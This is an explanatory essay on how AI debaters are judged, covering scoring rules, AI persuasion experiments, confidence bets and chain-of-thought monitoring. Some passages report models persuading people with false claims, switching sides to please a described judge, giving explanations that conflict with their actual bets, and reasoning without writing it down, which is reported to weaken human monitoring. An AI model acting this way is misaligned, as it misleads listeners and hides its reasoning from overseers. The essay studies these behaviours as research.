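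In this early contest, speeches by Project Debater, a narrow system, scored clearly higher than those by GPT-2, a fluent one. They scored fairly close to the human experts' speeches, though still significantly below them. This result does not show that readers prefer evidence to fluency, because GPT-2 was not fluent in the way that current models are. It was a small model by later standards and tended to lose coherence over a long text.

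One comparison in the study suggests that readers reward more than the validity of individual arguments. For one of the nine speeches, the researchers took arguments that Project Debater had found in newspapers, had people check that each was valid and on the right side, and put them one after another. These speeches scored lower than Project Debater's complete speeches, even though their arguments were cleaner than the machine could guarantee by itself. The complete speeches grouped and introduced their points, and opened with a general statement of what was at stake. They also contained the general arguments from the store, so the two kinds of speech differed in content as well as presentation.

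Project Debater's worst errors were irrelevant arguments. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it included arguments about livestock. On a motion against subsidising athletes, it gave several arguments about athletes' poor health and only partly addressed whether the subsidy was a good policy. Errors like these show that a system has matched words without following the argument, and the ratings did reflect the worst cases. Longer speeches also tended to be rated higher. In a second set of 36 motions, the system's speeches averaged 1,496 words on the motions where it scored best and 793 where it scored worst. Slonim and colleagues attribute this to how much relevant material the system could find, so the longer speeches may have been better for reasons other than length.

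The researchers tested rebuttal less thoroughly. Twenty raters read an opening speech by the machine, a human expert's speech against the motion, and a second speech by the machine. On 50 of the 78 motions, they gave the machine an average of at least 4 out of 5 for a "decent performance". But the human speech was a recorded answer to someone else's opening, so the machine never had to defend its own.

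### Winning by changing minds

Scoring a debate by how many people change their minds favours the side with more people left to convince. Slonim and colleagues point out that Project Debater could win over at most 21% of the San Francisco audience, and Natarajan at most 87%.

Suppose the two systems in the speed-camera debate appear before audiences of 200 people who all start with an opinion. The fluent system, which defends the cameras, always persuades 30% of those who disagree with it, while the terse system always persuades 20%. The fluent system is therefore the better persuader in every row of this invented table.

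| For and against at the start | Fluent system wins over | Terse system wins over | For and against at the end | Winner by change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160, 40 | 12 | 32 | 140, 60 | Terse |
| 120, 80 | 24 | 24 | 120, 80 | Tie |
| 100, 100 | 30 | 20 | 110, 90 | Fluent |
| 60, 140 | 42 | 12 | 90, 110 | Fluent |

In the top row, the terse system wins although it persuades a smaller share of its opponents and only 60 people agree with it at the end. In the bottom row, the fluent system wins with minority support. An organiser could correct for this by dividing the number of people each side won over by the number it could have won over, which gives 30% for the fluent system and 20% for the terse one in every row. That requires a record of how each person voted, because totals don't show how many people switched in each direction.

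Undecided voters can also cause two reasonable measures of opinion change to give different winners. Suppose 100 people start in favour of the cameras, 20 against and 80 undecided, and the final vote is 140 to 55, with five still undecided. The fluent system has gained 40 votes and the terse one 35, so the fluent system wins on votes gained. But support among people with an opinion has fallen from 83% to 72%, which looks like a victory for the terse system.

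*How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (Drutman, 2016) applied the second calculation to 119 debates from the series that later hosted Project Debater. The average shift toward the winner was 10.3 percentage points. Sides that started unpopular tended to gain, and popular ones tended to lose. Some of this is arithmetic, because a side that starts with 90% has little left to gain. But the pattern was strongest on science and technology and much weaker on politics and economics, so it also depends on how settled people's opinions are. The median shift was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics. An AI system could therefore appear about twice as persuasive because of the subjects it was assigned. Drutman notes that the audiences chose to attend and do not represent the public.

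The first vote may also be insincere. A post on Econlib questions whether 30% of one audience were truly undecided about whether it is wrong to pay for sex. Anyone who understands the scoring can help a side by claiming to be undecided at first and then voting for it. If ten supporters in an audience of 200 do this, their side gains five percentage points without persuading anybody. The post suggests that success also depends on appeals that immediately sound admirable. An obvious appeal has already affected the first vote, and one that needs a long explanation loses the audience. The objection about unlucky junctions probably needs too much explanation to do well under this rule.

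### Content, style and prior beliefs

In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues tested whether style alone could predict the winners of 118 debates from the same American series. A statistical model that used only features of the debaters' language picked the audience's winner 66% of the time. When the model also included the subjects each side argued about and how persuasive those subjects seemed to be, it was right 74% of the time. They concluded that winning sides used stronger arguments.

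Their result is good evidence that content matters to audiences, although eight percentage points amount to only nine or ten of the 118 debates. It is weaker evidence that audiences reward good reasoning. The model learned which arguments were strong from which sides won, so "strong" here means that an argument tends to go with winning, and a popular but wrong argument would count as strong.

Audiences also differ in which arguments they find strong. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied votes on the website debate.org, where many voters had stated their political and religious views. These views explained which debater persuaded a reader better than the debaters' use of language did. A debater who wins before an audience that shares its side's assumptions may have won because it had to justify fewer of them. Swapping sides helps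 with this only if the same people, or people with similar views, judge both debates.

*This House Debates AI* separates presentation from substance more directly, because its raters scored each separately. Belluzzo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, face 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn debates. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and the same as them on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the case was.

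If presentation had decided the verdicts, the model should have won well over half of them. It won 51.2% (256 of 500 individual verdicts), which suggests that these raters could enjoy a polished speech and still vote for the other side. Presentation may still have had a moderate effect. If the five raters of a debate mostly agreed with one another, the study has little more information than 100 independent verdicts would give, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%. The model's sixth place is a weaker sign of who argued better than its win rate, because high marks for presentation would raise an average score whether or not they won votes.

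Raters' opinions tended to move toward the side they named as the winner, whether that was the model or a human. They may have voted for the side that persuaded them, or they may have picked a winner for other reasons and then adjusted their opinions to match. In either case, raters' votes and their changes of opinion are not independent measures of a debate's quality.

### AI against expert persuaders

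The largest experiments had no opposing debater. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with one persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or to one of six AI models. These were in effect consultancies, so they show what persuades people rather than who would win a debate.

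The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The figures in the table are percentage points of agreement. The middle column compares each group with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | AI's lead over them |
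|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

A lead of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale is more than half of what the debaters achieved in total. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. The result agrees with PERSUASIO, in which crowdworkers also found models more persuasive than people.

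The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues then held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 either way.

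In a conversation without limits, most of what looked like superior argument depended on being able to write more and faster. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered. Two AI systems would usually be about equally fast, but they may differ a great deal in how much they write. A debate with no word limit could therefore favor the system that writes more, even though length has little to do with reasoning.

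The audience's starting opinions mattered here too. AI's advantage over humans was 8.7 points among people who started relatively opposed to the proposal and 3.7 points among those who started relatively favourable, perhaps because the second group had less room to move. The advantage was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. A comparison of the same two persuaders would therefore show a larger gap with some audiences than with others.

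### Number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from fitting more factual claims into a conversation. An automatic fact-checker counted about 37 checkable claims in an ordinary AI conversation and 12 when the AI had to keep to human limits. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. These are averages over hundreds of conversations, so counting claims wouldn't necessarily predict one person's reaction nearly as well.

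Several other explanations had less support. The number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, so padding alone would not have been enough. AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for such words did not reduce its lead. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a much smaller experiment, with 33 people, in which GPT-4 also made more arguments, wrote more and was more persuasive than the humans, although the humans were better at asking questions.

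But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, from about three to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and only tied with them. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have won comfortably. The debaters must have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing ones that suited the listener or by explaining them better. This is the part of persuasion closest to reasoning, but in the unrestricted conversations the AI made so many claims that the debaters' advantage in it didn't show.

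Accuracy made little difference to the listeners. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener suspected lying. When the researchers restricted the AI, listeners also rated the strength of its arguments about 12 points lower out of 100. People who say that one side had the stronger arguments may therefore be judging partly by how many arguments it made.

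### Two readings of the result

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit several explanations. The pessimistic one is that people hear a long list of facts, cannot check it, and take its length as a sign that the case is good. But listeners may instead give each new reason a little weight, or hear many arguments and find one that matters to them.

The psychologist Tom Stafford takes the more hopeful view. In a reply to the study, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he calls persuasion by facts "good news for human reasonableness, not bad". He argues that the AI had no secret technique, and that if persuasion needs evidence, reality limits what anyone can be persuaded of. His *Language models are persuasive* had already made this case about two earlier studies, in which providing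 information also worked better than psychological tactics. He expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable.

Stafford is right that changing one's mind in response to evidence is reasonable, and that it would be odd to prefer an audience that ignored facts. It can also be reasonable to trust a stranger's factual claims when most such claims are true. His view gets some support from the follow-up five to ten months later, when people who had talked to AI still showed a shift of 1.9 points, down from 12.9, while the effect of talking to humans was no longer detectable. If people had merely given in to the volume of text, one might expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans', but it didn't.

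However, the limit that Stafford relies on works slowly, if at all, within a single conversation. Listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones respond to what looks like evidence. This may be sensible given what they know, but their verdict then reflects how much apparent evidence a system can produce more than how well it reasons. Stafford notes that in one of the earlier studies the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, though inaccuracy did not itself make them persuasive. He compares this with bullshit in the philosophical sense, speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

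An opponent could check claims that listeners can't, but only if it has enough space. At the rate in these experiments, an AI system limited to three turns of 100 words, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, would make roughly six to ten checkable claims. An opponent with the same limit could properly examine perhaps a few of them. It would do better to find one objection that applies to many claims at once, as the terse system in the speed-camera debate could have done with the studies from other towns. It is uncertain whether an audience would give such an objection enough weight, since a listener counting claims would count it only once, however many it defeats. But in San Francisco, the votes moved toward the man who argued that the money would do more good elsewhere, even though most of the audience learned more from Project Debater.

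## Tests of the debaters' understanding, confidence and beliefs

Even a perfect judge sees only the transcript, and the objection about unlucky junctions would read the same whether a system had worked it out or remembered it from a statistics textbook. Several researchers have therefore tested debaters separately from the verdict to learn more about the systems.

### Debating and describing a debate

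De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked whether models that debate convincingly also understand the debate. For the study's 2025 preprint, they collected 51 debates. In 38 of them, a person with no professional debating experience argued with a model about a topic the person chose. In the other 13, two models argued with each other. Most of the models followed the rules of a dialogue game descended from Mackenzie's.

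The models debated well. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that some of the speakers were machines, rated 51% of the models' arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the people's. In another test, 15 listeners heard the debates read aloud in similar voices. They reported changing their position 62% of the time if they didn't know that AI was involved, and about 35% of the time if they did. Each group had only five or ten listeners, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

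De Wynter and Yuan then gave the transcripts to four other models, with the same instructions the annotators had received. The models judged whether each argument had reasons behind it, whether those reasons were relevant and supported the thesis, and whether the speaker had dealt with any counterarguments. The annotators agreed closely on such questions (kappa = 0.86), so the questions had fairly clear answers. The models' agreement with the annotators averaged 0.3 at best, and they often reported that an argument had no reasons when people had found some. On average, the models named the speaker to whom they had given the most points as the winner 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

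In the preprint, de Wynter and Yuan conclude that LLMs "do not understand the dialogue", but in the published abstract they write more cautiously that LLMs are "unable to show comprehension" of deeper structures. The cautious wording is better, because people have many skills they can't describe. Most English speakers know that "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" doesn't, but few could state the rule. A model might likewise answer an objection properly in a debate and label it wrongly afterwards. Labelling also requires other skills, such as dividing a speech into arguments the way the annotators did and keeping to a set format, which two of the four models often failed to do. A model that can supply reasons can presumably recognise them, so the labelling task itself probably caused some of the disagreement.

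But some of the questions concern things that a debater needs to know. Before every reply, it has to work out whether its opponent has answered its last point, so that it can decide whether to press the point or move on. If a model often got this wrong about other people's debates, there would be some reason to doubt that it understood its own. De Wynter and Yuan's results don't show this for any one model, because the study used different models to debate and to answer the questions, as a precaution against models favouring their own text. GPT-4 and its close relatives debated, while GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 answered the questions.

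A more direct test would not need labels. An experimenter could give a debater two versions of the same transcript, one in which the opponent answers the debater's objection and one in which the opponent changes the subject. A debater that gives the same next speech in both cases has not followed the exchange, even if the speech is well written.

### Confidence that rises on both sides

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether debaters can tell how a debate is going. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time. After each speech, a model bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, placing the first bet before it saw anything from its opponent. Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself under three sets of conditions.

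| Opponent and conditions | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| A copy, with both bets visible to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

When a model debates a copy of itself, exactly one of them wins, so their chances of winning must add up to 100% and average 50%, even if one side of the motion is easier to argue. If the opposition wins 70% of the time, a model that forecasts well will bet 70 when it opposes the motion and 30 when it defends it.

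The same arithmetic applies to debates between different models. A strong model may have good reason to bet 80, but then its opponents should bet 20. Instead, both sides' final bets were 75 or higher in 61.7% of these debates. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong for a single debate, because each side has just written a speech that the other hasn't seen, and both may have good reason to be confident. Over many debates, though, they are right, because models that bet 83 on average should win 83% of the time, and as a group they can win only half.

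The rise in confidence is a separate mistake. Someone who expects to be more confident in an hour already has a reason to be more confident now, so good forecasts don't rise on average. The models' bets rose under all four sets of conditions, even when the models had been told their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters who put their chances of winning at 65% on average, although their estimates varied far more than the models' did. The format may also have encouraged overconfidence. The prescribed rebuttal speech had a section on the speaker's own weak points, but the next section was headed "Why We Prevail", so each model had just written the case for its own victory when it placed its bet. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to consider why the opponent could win, confidence rose by only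 3 points, compared with 10 or 11 in most of the other debates. Part of the overconfidence therefore seems to come from acting as an advocate, and the same model might be less overconfident if it judged the debate as an outsider.

A debater that is overconfident on average may still be able to tell a strong position from a weak one. Prasad and Nguyen would have needed reliable verdicts to find out whether the models were more confident in the debates they went on to win.

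The researchers did not trust the verdicts of their jury of six AI judges, two copies each of three models. The jury gave the opposition 43 of 60 debates (71.7%), even though the motions set out a burden of proof for both sides. Between equal debaters, this would be an advantage of about 160 points on the Elo scale used in chess, two and a half times the gap between the top two models in the LLM Debate Benchmark. If the sides were equally easy, a result this lopsided would occur only about once in a thousand times. But with only six motions, a few that happened to favour the opposition could have produced it. Each model defended each side about equally often, which protects its overall record from this imbalance, but a single win could still be due to the side the model was given.

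The judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of debates. Prasad and Nguyen consider this poor, but six independent judges who each had an 85% chance of voting for the stronger side would be unanimous about as often. The finding of overconfidence does not depend on the judges, because it follows from the bets alone.

### Arguing for and against a model's own view

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether it matters if a debater's assigned side conflicts with its own view. They put 300 moral dilemmas and disputed questions to four models, five times each, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. They admit that this is a weak measure of belief, but it does identify answers that a model gives consistently. The models then debated one another from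 both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but there is another explanation. Suppose Claude argues for its belief that obeying the law matters more than keeping a promise, while GPT-4o has to argue against its own belief. Since the question has only two sides, GPT-4o must also believe that obeying the law matters more. So whenever only one debater is arguing for what it believes, both models favour its side. That side may win because it has a better case, or because the judge favours it too.

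The judge's behaviour makes this a serious possibility. When both debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model defended it. Researchers could isolate the effect of belief by having two models with opposite beliefs each defend the same side against the same opponent. If belief helps, the model that agrees with the side should do better than its general strength would predict.

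Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat generally rated the argument against the belief as better. It rated these arguments as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the other side. The models won less often when arguing against their beliefs, even though their arguments for that side were generally rated better.

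The researchers suggest that lying takes people more effort and may lead to more elaborate accounts, though they doubt that this carries over to AI. A simpler explanation is that a debater defending an unpopular position needs more evidence because it can rely less on what the judge already accepts. The two assessments also came from different models, and none of the four criteria covered whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Whatever the explanation, a higher win rate here did not indicate better arguments, even as rated by an LLM judge.

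### Advocacy, choice and concession

A debater with an assigned side, like a barrister, has to find the best case for a conclusion that somebody else has chosen. This takes reasoning, because the debater has to find relevant evidence and anticipate objections. But the debater does not have to weigh the evidence and decide what to conclude. The terse system's speeches against the speed cameras therefore do not show whether it would have said, if asked, that the cameras probably work.

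Letting debaters choose their own side gives some evidence of what they believe, as long as the choice reflects their judgment of the question. But in Carro and colleagues' study, models often switched to the side the judge would like when the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief. They rarely switched without such a description. An organiser who wants to know what a debater thinks should therefore ask before revealing anything about the judge. Free choice can also leave nothing to debate, since both systems may choose the same side.

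Concessions would also be informative, because a debater that grants a good objection shows that it has recognised one. But conceding makes defeat more likely under most scoring rules, so a refusal to concede may be tactical. The organiser could remove this incentive by asking each debater privately, after the last speech, how likely the motion is to be true. For motions with known answers, the organiser could score these replies separately with the Brier score, as Rahman and colleagues did with their participants' answers.

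In the camera debate, the terse system could press its objection in public while privately giving an 85% chance that the cameras had reduced accidents. If the cameras had reduced accidents, its Brier score would be 0.02, where lower is better. A system that had come to believe its own argument and answered 15% would score 0.72. The two systems might have made identical speeches, so only their private answers would show which had judged the evidence better.

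### Token probabilities and stated reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) examined whether these probabilities indicate how good an argument is. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued that a student's essay deserved a certain range of marks, and another copy criticised that assessment. The debate had no winner, but GPT-5-mini scored both copies on following instructions, justifying their claims and citing evidence.

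Arguments the model wrote with greater confidence tended to get higher marks, but the link was weak. The average correlation was 0.34 for the advocate and 0.18 for the critic, so confidence accounted for about 11% and 3% of the variation in marks. The probabilities were better at detecting severe failures, such as invented evidence. Given one response with such a failure and one without, they could be used to pick out the flawed one 80% of the time for the advocate and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% by guessing. These figures are optimistic, because for each one Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest result.

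A high probability also shows only that the model found the wording predictable. A stock argument is predictable because it appears often in the training data, whether or not it is a good argument. If LLM judges also favour text they find predictable, some of the correlation may reflect that preference. The results so far cover only essay marking with one small model. They give an organiser little basis for using token probabilities to check a debater's reasoning, and even less for checking that of a critic such as the terse system.

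### Written reasoning and what lies behind it

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An organiser could read it to see how a debater arrived at its argument. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates the question of why a model gave an answer from the question of what steps it took. In a debate with assigned sides, the first question is easy to answer, at least in part, since the terse system opposed the motion because the organiser told it to. The second question is more interesting, because the system may have either worked out its objection or remembered it.

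A model's written reasoning may not be a reliable way to answer that question. Prasad and Nguyen asked their debaters to explain each bet in private. When an explanation included a number, the number conflicted with the bet 9.4% of the time in debates between different models. The figure was 20.4% when a model debated its copy and both could see the bets, and in most of the conflicts the bet was higher than the explanation supported. Even a match doesn't prove that the explanation produced the bet, because a model can choose a bet first and then write an explanation to fit it.

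Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. One AISI test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

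Models seem to get better at reasoning without writing it down as they improve generally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at this. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect the trend to continue as models become more intelligent.

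The amount of reasoning written in a debate speech is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning the system did. A short speech may rest on a long calculation that the system never wrote down, or on none at all. Even when a speech lays out every step, those steps may be a justification composed afterwards rather than a record of how the system reached its conclusion. Unwritten reasoning could also partly explain why extended reasoning made so little difference to ratings in the LLM Debate Benchmark.

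A reader can check whether the terse system's objection is right without knowing how the system arrived at it. To test whether the system understands the objection, an experimenter has to change the case and see whether the argument changes too. Suppose the town had chosen the ten junctions at random instead of for their bad record. They would then be no more likely to have had an unlucky year than a lucky one, and the objection would fail. A system that understands the objection should drop it and look for another, such as the possibility that accidents fell across the whole town that year. A system that has only memorised it will probably keep repeating that junctions picked for a bad year tend to improve.
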